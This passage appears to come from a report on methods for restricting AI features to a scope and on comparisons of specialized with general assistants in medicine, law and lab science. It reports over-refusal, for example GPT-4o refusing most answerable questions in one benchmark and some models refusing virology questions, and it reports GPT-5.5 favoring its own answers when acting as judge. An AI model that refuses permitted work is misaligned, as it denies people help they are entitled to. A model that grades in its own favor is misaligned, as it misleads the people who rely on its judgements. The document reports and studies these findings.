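A reminder placed after the user's message can work better than a longer prompt. Lei and colleagues used one to tell the model to go back to the system prompt and decide whether to respond before answering. It raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from 54 to 95, and the model still accepted 98% of in-scope requests. But it cut in-scope acceptance from 97% to 57% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller closed model. Results were also inconsistent for versions of Qwen-3 that reason at length before replying, which scored higher than the ordinary versions at two sizes and lower at five.

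A model that answers one out-of-scope request can also become more likely to answer others in the same conversation. As a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B normally refused 99.6% of plain out-of-scope requests, but only 53% after it had answered a disguised one.

### A separate classifier

Alternatively, a second, usually smaller model can screen each message before the main model sees it. It uses the message, and sometimes a description of the scope, to estimate the probability that the request is off-topic. The feature declines requests that score above a threshold set by the maker. Unlike the system prompt, the threshold is a number the maker can adjust, but raising it to avoid declining valid requests also lets more off-topic ones through.

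Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built a classifier to detect off-topic messages for teams that have no real users yet. They had GPT-4o write system prompts with on-topic and off-topic user messages, then trained small models to tell the two kinds of message apart. On 17,201 held-out synthetic pairs of prompts and messages, the best classifier caught 99% of off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off-topic. GPT-4o with only an instruction to refuse off-topic messages caught 97%, and 94% of its refusals were correct.

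Those figures would look worse in ordinary use. Half of the invented data was off-topic, and if the same was true of the test pairs, GPT-4o wrongly refused about 6% of the legitimate messages. If only 50 of a feature's 1,000 messages were off-topic, at the same rates GPT-4o would correctly refuse 48 or 49 of them and wrongly refuse about 59 of the other 950, so more than half of its refusals would be mistakes. The best classifier would make only about 10 mistakes if real messages resemble the invented ones, but Chua and colleagues warn that they may not.

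*CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo spotted off-topic turns better when it only had to classify them than when it also had to hold the conversation. As a classifier, it still caught only 58% of them, and the separate classification step added a delay.

An intent classifier's confidence score can also serve as a scope filter, but it may admit many out-of-scope requests or reject many in-scope ones. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das tested this approach on CLINC150 in October 2026 using "decision models", which return a probability for each option on a list without writing any text. For each model, they set a threshold that kept errors on accepted in-scope requests near 5%. Jev, a commercial model, accepted 92% of in-scope requests but also 31% of out-of-scope ones. Kev-9B, an open model, accepted only 61%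 of in-scope requests and 1.5% of out-of-scope ones.

The score reflects how clearly one option beats the others, so an out-of-scope request can still score high. If the lease feature's options are "dates", "money" and "repairs", a question about whether a late fee is legal may strongly match "money". Adding an explicit "out of scope" option cut the rate of wrongly accepted requests to 19.5% for Jev, which still handled 92.5% of in-scope requests, and from 16.5% to 3.5% for Qwen3.6-27B. Several smaller models rarely chose the new option, so it did little for them.

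### Training the model to refuse

Fine-tuning builds the limit into the model. The maker trains the model on requests to accept, each paired with a good answer, and requests to reject, each paired with a refusal. The model then takes in the same text as before but is more likely to refuse requests that resemble the rejected examples. It fails on requests that resemble neither group.

At IBM, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared this with four other methods:

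- **System prompt:** an instruction to answer only certain tasks. The other methods used this too.
- **Preference training:** pairs of replies that show the model which one to prefer.
- **Probe:** a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and decides whether to accept.
- **Circuit Breakers:** training that disrupts the model's internal activity on rejected requests and leaves it nearly unchanged on accepted ones.

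In one test they limited a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to six kinds of language task, such as summarizing and judging the sentiment of a review. The rejected examples were all math and program-execution problems. They then tried the model on more requests of those kinds and on kinds that had not appeared in training at all:

| Method | In-scope wrongly refused | Familiar out-of-scope refused | Unfamiliar out-of-scope refused |
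|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated wrongful refusals and gave the best answers to in-scope requests. But the fine-tuned model refused unfamiliar requests less often than the model without fine-tuning did with only the system prompt. It had learned to refuse math specifically, much as the classifier Qian and colleagues tested had learned its training examples.

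In other tests, Yunis and colleagues largely fixed this by drawing the rejected examples from more kinds of task, without changing the number of examples. Fine-tuning worked best with this variety, while Circuit Breakers did relatively well when the examples covered few kinds of task. The maker of the lease feature should therefore collect poems, recipes and coding questions as well as questions about tenancy law. This need not take much data, since most of the methods worked with as few as 128 examples.

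The results of Circuit Breakers varied widely with small changes in settings. The method also tends to produce gibberish instead of a polite refusal. When asked for a letter to a younger self, one model repeated the word "TV" over and over. A maker who uses this method has to detect such output and replace it with a proper message.

Lei and colleagues had much less success with fine-tuning. They trained two models on 2,000 examples from ten assistants, and Qwen-3 4B's refusal rate for plain out-of-scope requests fell from 60% to 3%. One possible reason is that a single model had to learn ten scopes and rely on the system prompt to tell which one applied, whereas Yunis and colleagues trained each model for one fixed scope. The accepted answers may also have done harm, because Lei and colleagues generated them without a system prompt, which could have taught the model to ignore it. A lease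 feature has a fixed scope, so it is closer to the IBM setup.

### Checking that the sources contain the answer

If the feature retrieves passages before answering, it can also check whether they contain the answer. If they don't, it replies that the documents don't cover the question. The main model can do this check as part of its reply, or a separate classifier can do it first.

Search alone can't determine whether a question can be answered from the available documents. In *ELOQ*, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) created more than 10,000 questions that each seem answerable from a particular news article but aren't. A language model listed an article's claims, deleted some, guessed what they might have been, and turned the wrong guesses into questions. For example, an article about football injuries led to a question about why the Minnesota Vikings had drafted one of the players,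 which the article never discussed. Peng and colleagues then searched 2,000 articles with each question. The top result was the article the question was based on 46% to 56% of the time, depending on the search method. Similarly, a tenant's question about subletting could bring up the closest clause in a lease that says nothing about subletting.

Models often answered questions even when the article did not contain the answer. When told only to answer from the article, Llama 3.3 70B pointed out the missing answer 71% of the time, and the older GPT-3.5 did so 14% of the time. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised Llama's rate to 82%. A prompt to reason step by step raised it to 92%, but that prompt also told the model to state explicitly when the document had no answer, so the reasoning may not account for the whole increase. These percentages cover only unanswerable questions, so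 a model that always replied "not in the document" would score 100%.

Peng and colleagues also trained a detector on the internal activity of Llama 3.2 3B. On a smaller, human-checked set that included answerable questions too, the detector was about as accurate as directly questioning the far larger Llama 3.1 70B. The small model's internal activity held the information needed to spot an unanswerable question, even though its replies often didn't reflect it.

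The same check can also reject questions the feature should answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered answerable questions and their source passages, for example by removing a key fact or adding a contradiction. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases where it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Other models had trouble identifying what was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with a single document, refusing and giving the right reason in 73% of cases, but only 36% with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 did best with several, at 47%. The feature has to identify the right reason if it is going to tell the tenant what to do next, because a missing page and two conflicting clauses call for different advice.

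A source can also contain a wrong answer. In August 2026, Setiawan tested this with three small models in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. The models were told to decline if the passages were insufficient. They answered at most 3% of questions when the passages lacked the answer, but 41.6% when one passage contained a plausible false answer. Most of the answers in the second case repeated the falsehood. The models were following the prompt, because the passages did appear sufficient.

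Setiawan also had the models answer each question without any documents, and made them decline if the two answers differed. This cut the 41.6% to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers. It would work poorly for a lease feature, since the model can't give the tenant's rent without reading the lease.

Real document collections can mislead in the same way, even when nobody has planted a falsehood. *Carolina Guide* (2026) reports a small test of a university policy assistant, which refused 12 of the 14 requests it should have refused and answered 14 of 15 ordinary ones. In one of the two cases where it failed to refuse, a question about the Aiken campus retrieved a document from the Columbia campus, and the check didn't flag it. A feature that searches tenancy law could confuse two states in the same way. Labelling each document by state and searching only those for the relevant state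 would prevent this error more reliably than asking a model to notice it.

### Combining the methods

A maker can put a classifier in front of the model, an instruction in the system prompt and a source check at the end. Suppose the classifier and the source check each let through 30% of out-of-scope requests and wrongly block 5% of in-scope ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of out-of-scope requests get past both, but almost 10% of in-scope requests are wrongly blocked.

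The classifier and the source check will probably miss some of the same requests. Both are likely to stop the poem, since it is nothing like a lease question and the lease contains no poem. The question about Ohio law could easily pass both, especially if the collection includes the state's tenancy law. To catch it, the maker has to name legal questions in the system prompt, in the refusal examples or as an option for the classifier.

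Over-refusal can also be concentrated in particular topics. In *Steering to Say No* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, one baseline method often rejected in-scope questions in some subjects but not in others. A lease feature with an overall refusal rate of only 5% might still refuse half of all questions about eviction because they sound like requests for legal advice.

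## Specialized products compared with general assistants

A specialized product usually combines several of the limits described above, such as instructions to decline unsuitable questions and a restricted set of sources. OpenEvidence, for example, answers clinical questions from the medical literature and is free to verified clinicians in the United States. A doctor could also ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini the same questions. Researchers have compared the two kinds of product in medicine, law and laboratory science, with conflicting results. The results conflict most in medicine, where one study from mid-2026 found OpenEvidence better than general models and another found it worse.

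### Two medical studies with opposite results

In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues at NYU Langone Health compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant sold with the medical reference work UpToDate. *Nature Medicine* published a heavily revised version in June 2026 as *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. In that version, the general models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

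The general models did better on all three tests in the revised study. One used 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of US medical licensing exams. Another used 500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published with scoring criteria. The third used 100 real queries that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's own privacy-compliant version of GPT.

Twelve physicians rated the answers to the real queries from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer. The journal's *Peer Review File* gives the results, which include Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results:

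| System | Average rating | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the two clinical tools, but the systems did not differ significantly in how often they produced harmful content or hallucinations (made-up statements).

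UpToDate's low rating is hard to interpret because the product refused some questions. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest mark, an average of 3.17 would mean that the answers it did give averaged about 3.7, roughly level with the general models. Its problem would then be low coverage rather than high selective risk. If the average excludes refusals, its answers were weaker than the general models'.

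OpenEvidence seldom refused, and its lowest rating was 2.84, for clarity. Vishwanath and colleagues took this to mean that it had the knowledge but communicated it badly. That may be too generous, because if the overall rating is a plain average of the four ratings, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, still below each general model's overall average. In their notes on low-rated answers, the physicians also mentioned missing safety information 12 times for OpenEvidence and two to four times for each general model. But the notes were optional, and the researchers devised the error categories only afterwards.

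Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They used a set of 620 questions, named Real-POCQi, that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. 149 physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions from their own specialties, judging on five measures which answer was better or whether the two were about equal. They made 1,156 comparisons of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

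The main result for each system is its win difference:

- win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

A system that always won would score 100%, and one that won and lost equally often would score zero. These are the scores on three of the five measures:

| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7% | +29.6% | +38.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1% | +3.5% | −2.7% |
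| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5% | −13.7% | −14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1% | −19.4% | −22.1% |

The 24.7-point accuracy figure is the difference between how often physicians judged OpenEvidence's answer more accurate and how often they judged it less accurate, not a difference in error rates. Out of every 100 comparisons, they judged its answer more accurate in about 41, less accurate in about 17, and about as accurate in the other 42. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers rated "much better" or "much worse", the difference fell to 9.6 points. The physicians had no answer key, and half of their ratings took about two minutes or less.

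### Why the results differ

The studies differed in almost every part of their design:

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real queries | A hospital's GPT service | OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Rating method | Each answer separately, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Website | API (a connection for software) |
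| Date of OpenEvidence's answers | September 2025 and February 2026 | June 2026 |
| OpenEvidence's role | None | Supplied queries, ran the survey, paid the raters |

Each team took its real queries from users of the kind of product that won its comparison. This matters because doctors choose a tool to suit the question. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a medical research and education center, told Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence is good for a simple lookup such as a drug dose, but that a tricky case calls for a second opinion from a general model. If many doctors do the same, OpenEvidence's logs will contain more lookups and a hospital's GPT logs more open-ended problems. Real-POCQi does include many short factual questions, such as what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass. Feng and colleagues also left out follow-up questions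 and requests for translation, documentation or summaries.

The source of the queries can't fully explain the disagreement, because both teams also used HealthBench, whose questions came from neither group of users. General models led on HealthBench in the NYU study, but in the later study OpenEvidence had an accuracy win difference of 14.1% on 187 HealthBench questions. Newer general models can't explain the reversal either, because both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicians rated it highest in one study, and in the other it lost to OpenEvidence more often than it won.

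For the exam and HealthBench questions, Vishwanath and colleagues compared general models' answers from February 2026 with clinical tools' answers from September to November 2025, according to the *Peer Review File*. The clinical tools may have improved between those dates. All the systems answered the real queries in February, which makes that comparison fairer. Feng and colleagues tested OpenEvidence four months later, by which time it may have changed.

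Formatting may also have contributed. Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's API because copying answers from its website can spoil the layout or cut off text, and they displayed every answer in the same style. The NYU researchers queried the clinical tools through their websites, and OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, the rating that damaged formatting would most directly affect.

Side-by-side comparisons can favor longer answers. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons. Its accuracy win difference was −23.2% when its answer was shorter and 2.1% when it was longer. OpenEvidence led by 17.2% when its answer was shorter and by 35.9% when it was longer, so length affected the size of its lead but was not the reason it led.

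OpenEvidence's involvement is a more serious concern. It worked out the data collection plan with two of the researchers and emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the survey. About half of the raters had accounts with the company. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win difference was 33.8% among these raters and 22.6% among the others, so familiarity probably explains only part of its lead. None of the researchers is affiliated with OpenEvidence, and Feng ran the statistics without knowing which system was which. These precautions do a lot to protect the ratings from bias, but questions from other doctors might still produce a different winner.

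Neither study establishes which kind of product is more accurate in general. A hospital choosing between a specialized product and a general assistant would learn more by collecting its own doctors' questions and having specialists check each product's answers against sources.

### The dispute over the *Nature Medicine* study

The peer reviewers first saw a much weaker version of the study. It tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only on MedQA and HealthBench. No physicians rated the answers, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was the only grader. In the *Peer Review File*, one reviewer called the grading circular because OpenAI had also built HealthBench and one of the top-scoring systems. The reviewer added that the public test questions could have been in the general models' training data, and that it was unfair to query some products through a website and others through an API.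 The reviewer also thought that two clinical tools and three general models were too few to support conclusions about whole categories.

In response, Vishwanath and colleagues added the real queries, which had never been public, and the twelve physicians. They replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They dropped the comparisons between categories and limited their main conclusion to "particular tasks". They kept querying the clinical tools through websites because the tools had no public APIs.

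The reviewer still objected that the general models were grading a test they were also taking, and wrote, "We are being played by the tech companies." The researchers agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary. Feng and colleagues later found some support for the reviewer's objection. When they had general models judge the same pairs of answers that the physicians had judged, GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. A combined jury of three models did no better than chance at reproducing the physicians' rankings, although individual models usually agreed with the physicians about the best system.

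The reviewer also suggested giving all the answers the same length and format. Vishwanath and colleagues refused, arguing that length and format are part of what a clinician gets from a product. That is a good reason if the aim is to choose a product, but it leaves open whether the losing product's answers were medically worse or just badly presented.

Another reviewer pointed out that public benchmarks partly measure how new a model is, which helps general models because their makers update them more often. If progress in general models slowed, specialized tools might catch up. The researchers agreed and described their results as a snapshot.

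Spichak reports that after publication, OpenEvidence sent the journal a letter demanding a retraction and a public apology. The company criticized the use of MedQA and HealthBench and alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its API to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it declined. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal required.

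OpenEvidence's complaint about contaminated benchmarks has some merit, but it doesn't apply to the 100 private queries. UpToDate had a better argument against those queries, calling the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. The researchers released their scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set, so nobody else can check whether the queries favored general models. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, published all their questions, answers and ratings.

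Two outside researchers, Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, told Spichak that the real queries were the most compelling part of the study. Ghassemi thought physicians' overall impressions would favor general models, which write more fluently. That could help explain the NYU result, but physicians' impressions favored OpenEvidence in the later study. Ghassemi also said there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health.

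### A medical benchmark that measures harm

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) supports the specialized tools. It measures how much harm a system's advice might cause, instead of asking physicians which answer they prefer. Its 1,100 tasks come from cases in which a primary care doctor consults a specialist, and its harm measurements are based on 12,747 expert judgments about 4,249 possible steps in managing the patients.

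In the current version, dated July 2026, four clinical tools outperformed 20 general models. The worst system's advice could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a step the patient needed. Incomplete answers and missing safety information were also the most common complaints in the NYU physicians' notes. A test that only counts false statements would therefore miss most of the severe errors, and a cautious tool could score well on it just by recommending less.

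The gap was smaller in the benchmark's first version, where a general model beat one of the specialized tools. According to ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions*, the clinical tool AMBOSS LiSA scored 62.3%, followed by the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.9%, the specialized tool Glass Health at 59.0% and GPT-5 at 58.3%. The specialized tools are also hard to rank against each other. After the July revision, AMBOSS announced in *Independent benchmark* (2026) that its product was first again, while Doximity said that its own tool ranked first for safety.

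*First, do NOHARM* also includes a randomized study of 101 generalist physicians. Those with AI help did better than those with conventional resources, but they scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone and often left out valuable recommendations the AI had made. Because of this under-reliance, a product's benchmark score can overstate how well its users will do with it.

These rankings go out of date quickly. On September 8, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported that OpenEvidence's new Darwin model had answered every MedQA question correctly. MedQA can no longer distinguish the best systems. On the same day, *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW School of Pharmacy, 2026) described OpenEvidence's medication errors, including a misreading of research and a dangerously high dose. The pharmacy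 researchers presumably tested an earlier version. Still, drug doses are the kind of simple lookup for which Rodman prefers OpenEvidence, so a doctor should not assume that a specialized tool makes errors only on hard or unusual questions.

### Legal research

By 2023, LexisNexis was promising "hallucination-free" linked citations in its specialized legal product, and Thomson Reuters said that its own avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested these claims with 202 preregistered legal questions. It compared three specialized tools with GPT-4, which had no access to search or legal documents.

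They counted a hallucination whenever an answer contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Incomplete answers were refusals and answers without proper citations. The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers:

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
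| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

All three specialized tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but only Lexis+ AI was clearly more reliable when it gave a complete answer. Ask Practical Law AI had the same 17% hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but only because it failed to give a complete answer to most questions. It drew solely on articles by an in-house team of lawyers, while Lexis+ AI and Westlaw also searched cases and statutes. Its narrow sources greatly reduced coverage and did little to lower selective risk, the error rate among the questions it answered.

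The tools also misread the documents they found. Westlaw sometimes cited a real case but reported the opposite of what the court had decided. In a trial run before the main study, Ask Practical Law AI was asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. Ginsburg had joined the majority, but the tool gave a reason involving copyright law for her supposed dissent.

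General assistants have since gained web search, which removed one of GPT-4's main handicaps. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared ChatGPT with the specialized tools Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage on 200 questions about US law. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product each came from. Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%.

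When the products gave a response, the specialized tools were 78% to 81% accurate and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. The specialized tools scored six points higher on average for their sources, which adds only 2.4 points to the weighted total. Better sources may be worth more than that to a lawyer, because they make an answer easier to check. All four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers working without generative AI.

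The restriction to legal databases also had a drawback. ChatGPT had better sources in the one category that required the most recent information, which it could find on the open web. It also did equally well whether a question involved one jurisdiction or several, while the specialized tools did worse on questions involving several. Only 14 questions involved several jurisdictions, however, so this difference may not hold more widely.

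The products behaved differently when they couldn't find a source. Midpage could not find the right documents for eight questions and gave no response to three more because of technical faults. ChatGPT also failed to find the right source eight times, but it would answer from its general knowledge anyway. This earned it some partial credit in the test, though a lawyer who needs a citation might prefer the tool not to answer.

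LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, whose products Magesh and colleagues had tested, did not take part. Vals AI includes products only with their makers' consent and lets makers withdraw before publication, so the published scores are probably higher than those of a random sample of products. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. The near tie applies only to three smaller tools whose makers let Vals AI publish their results.

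### Laboratory science

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models, rather than finished products, on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science that require interpreting evidence such as spectra, gel images and microscope pictures. The four science-specialized models averaged 25.0%, compared with 37.3% for the 24 general models. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%.

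The most common reason for failure was misreading an image, for example taking the wrong value from a graph. The second most common was relying on familiar scientific patterns when the image showed something else. Extra training on scientific facts would not obviously fix either problem, and a broad model can learn image skills from many other tasks. The result fits the argument that general training helps when tasks share basic skills.

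However, it is weak evidence about specialization as a whole. All four specialized models belong to one family, Intern-S, because few science models can process images. The best of them scored 29.0%, ahead of several general models. Han and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes some of the general models in the test. They acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of specialization from the effects of differences in size, training and settings.

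General models also have limits. Claude models refused some of the biology questions about viruses, or their safety filters blocked a response. The researchers counted both as wrong answers. A laboratory that works on viruses might therefore find a highly capable general assistant less useful than its overall score suggests.

### Comparing one model at two scopes

None of these studies tests the same model with both a narrow and a broad scope. A specialized product can differ from a general assistant in its model, sources, instructions and layout at the same time, and its maker may not disclose any of them. Vishwanath and colleagues could not explain why the clinical tools did worse, because they did not know how the tools worked. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customization for its users, but they gave the general models little clinical prompting and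 say that better prompts might improve those models' results.

Features other than scope can make a large difference to scores. The score of Qwen3.8 Flash, a general model, rose from 36.6% to 45.5% when Han and colleagues gave it web search and the ability to run code. That increase is about nine points, compared with a gap of about 12 between the averages of the general and specialized models. Some of the increase may come from differences in how the researchers ran the two tests. But someone comparing a specialized product that has search with a general one that does not could easily mistake the benefit of search for a benefit of specialization.

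Of these studies, the test of Westlaw's tool comes closest to a same-model comparison, because Magesh and colleagues believed the tool ran on GPT-4. The tool hallucinated on 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 alone, but it also gave fewer accurate answers (42% compared with 49%). Among complete answers, the hallucination rates were nearly the same. Taken at face value, these figures show that the legal product mainly made GPT-4 give fewer complete answers.

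But the comparison didn't isolate the effect of specialization. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably led it to guess more. The Westlaw tool had legal documents to work from and wrote long answers, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to include a false statement. Its exact model and instructions were also unknown. The Lang1 tests described earlier controlled the model better, but they varied its training, not what users could ask.

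The maker of the lease feature could run a cleaner test by giving one model the same 300 leases twice, once with the summary button's instructions and once with an open assistant's, and asking for the same summary each time. Any consistent difference in errors would then come from the instructions. Repeating the test with and without the state's tenancy law in both versions would show how much the sources contribute. The maker would also need to include questions at the edge of the feature's scope, such as the one about clause 9. The medical and legal studies provide little evidence about such questions, because nearly all of their questions were within the specialized products' field.

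Even a clean test of this kind would measure only the products' competence. The physicians who rated answers for the NYU and Real-POCQi studies, and the graders for Vals AI, did not know which product had produced each answer. Their ratings therefore exclude any effect that a specialist name has on how carefully people check a product's work.

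## How users judge what a system can do

Unlike the graders in the medical and legal studies, ordinary users nearly always know which product they are using. Before reading any summaries, the tenant can judge the system only by the button's label and their existing opinion of AI. After a few summaries, the tenant can also judge from experience. Users can misjudge the system's competence at both stages, because a label can suggest an ability the system lacks and experience with one task can mislead people about another.

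### Specialist labels

Research that predates chatbots suggests that people presume specialists are better. In *Technology and Roles* (1996), Nass, Reeves and Leshner showed people the same news and entertainment programs, either on one television labelled for both or on two televisions, one labelled for news and the other for entertainment. Viewers rated the programs more highly on the specialist televisions. Koh and Sundar (2010), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Processing of Specialist Versus Generalist Sources in Online Media*, found the same presumption about web sources.

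In *Jack of All Trades or Master of One?*, Chernev (2007) found a similar effect with consumer goods. Shoppers compared a product that did one thing with an all-in-one product that did the same thing and more. They tended to think the all-in-one product was worse at the shared function, even when both products were described as performing it equally well. Chernev attributed this to compensatory reasoning, the assumption that a product with an extra strength must be weaker somewhere else.

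If the same presumption applied to AI, people would rate a "lease assistant" above ChatGPT on leases before trying either. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested a medical version of this on 1,502 US adults. They told each participant that health advice came from one of three sources: a licensed nurse replying through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, which they described as not purpose-built for clinical use. Participants read three conversations, about eating eggs when one has high cholesterol, going to the emergency room for chest discomfort, and egg freezing. The credibility and "should follow it" ratings in the table cover only the first two conversations.

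| Source | Competence (of 7) | Benevolence (of 7) | Credibility of the advice (of 5) | Patient should follow it (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 5.60 | 5.39 | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 4.82 | 4.76 | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 4.88 | 4.81 | 3.21 | 3.22 |

Labeling the AI a nurse did not make it seem more competent than ChatGPT, and it was still rated well below a human nurse. The study was large enough to detect a useful benefit from the label. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the AI nurse's advantage over ChatGPT was plausibly no more than about 0.1 points of competence, while the human nurse led both by more than 0.7 points.

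Landrum and colleagues offer three explanations. Unlike Chernev's shoppers, each participant saw only one source and so did not compare a specialist with a generalist. ChatGPT is also famous, while the AI nurse was new to everyone. People may also already believe that general AI systems are competent in most fields, including health, and a mild remark about ChatGPT's purpose may not have changed their minds.

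These explanations have different consequences for the maker of a lease feature. If the lack of a comparison was the reason, a specialist label could still help in an app store, where the feature appears beside general assistants. If ChatGPT's fame was the reason, the label might help against an unknown chatbot. If people already think general AI can do almost anything, the label will add little anywhere. The experiment can't separate the three explanations, because the AI nurse differed from ChatGPT in both specialization and fame, and every participant saw only one source.

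The study also provides little evidence about reliance. Participants judged advice given to a fictional patient and had nothing at stake. All the advice in the cholesterol and chest-pain conversations was sound, even where it was surprising, so the results don't show whether a specialist label makes people accept wrong answers. The researchers also removed anyone who couldn't correctly name the source. Real users often pay less attention to labels, so a label would probably affect them even less.

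Participants who were skeptical of medicine did respond to the label. They agreed, for example, that home remedies are often better than a doctor's prescriptions. The more skeptical people were, the more competent they thought the AI nurse was, with a correlation of 0.18. There was no such link for ChatGPT. Landrum and colleagues suggest that the AI nurse seemed to offer medical expertise without the medical establishment. The correlation is weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings, and it comes from an exploratory analysis. If it holds up, the label would have the most effect on the people least inclined to check the advice with a doctor.

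The content of the advice affected its credibility about as much as its source did. Participants rated intuitive advice 0.34 points more credible than counterintuitive advice, and the gap grew to 0.48 points in the chest-pain case. Similarly, a tenant may believe a lease summary that describes typical terms but doubt one that includes an unusual clause, even though finding such clauses is the main reason to read a summary.

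### Descriptions and metaphors

Short descriptions of AI may not affect trust much either. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025), 280 Italians each read a history of AI, a technical account of its abilities, or a recipe for tiramisu. They then rated imaginary AI systems for medicine, insurance and personal relationships. Neither text about AI produced significantly more trust than the recipe.

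Trust clearly depended on the system's purpose. People trusted AI most in insurance and least in relationships. They also trusted systems that recommend more than systems that generate, except in medicine. The texts described AI in general, so the study did not test specialist labels. But the results suggest that a button labeled "Summarize this contract" shows users the field and the task, which they care about, and that a paragraph about the underlying technology would add little.

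The metaphor used to introduce a system can change how people feel about it after they use it. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe and colleagues gave 260 people a chatbot that human operators were secretly running, and varied only the metaphor. Comparing the chatbot to a toddler, for example, implied low competence. People led to expect little rated the chatbot more favorably afterwards than people led to expect a lot, though it performed equally well for both.

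In a separate study, people who had not yet tried the chatbot were more attracted to it when the metaphor implied high competence. Companies seeking new customers therefore have more reason to promise high competence than companies trying to keep existing ones. The study measured how much people liked the chatbot and wanted to use it, and a user who is pleasantly surprised by a chatbot isn't necessarily better at noticing its mistakes.

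### Expecting the same ability everywhere

An earlier paper, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), measured something close to the "illusion of universal competence" that Ibrahim and colleagues warned about. In January 2023, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either an AI or another person. The researchers chose AI partners about as accurate as the human ones on each topic.

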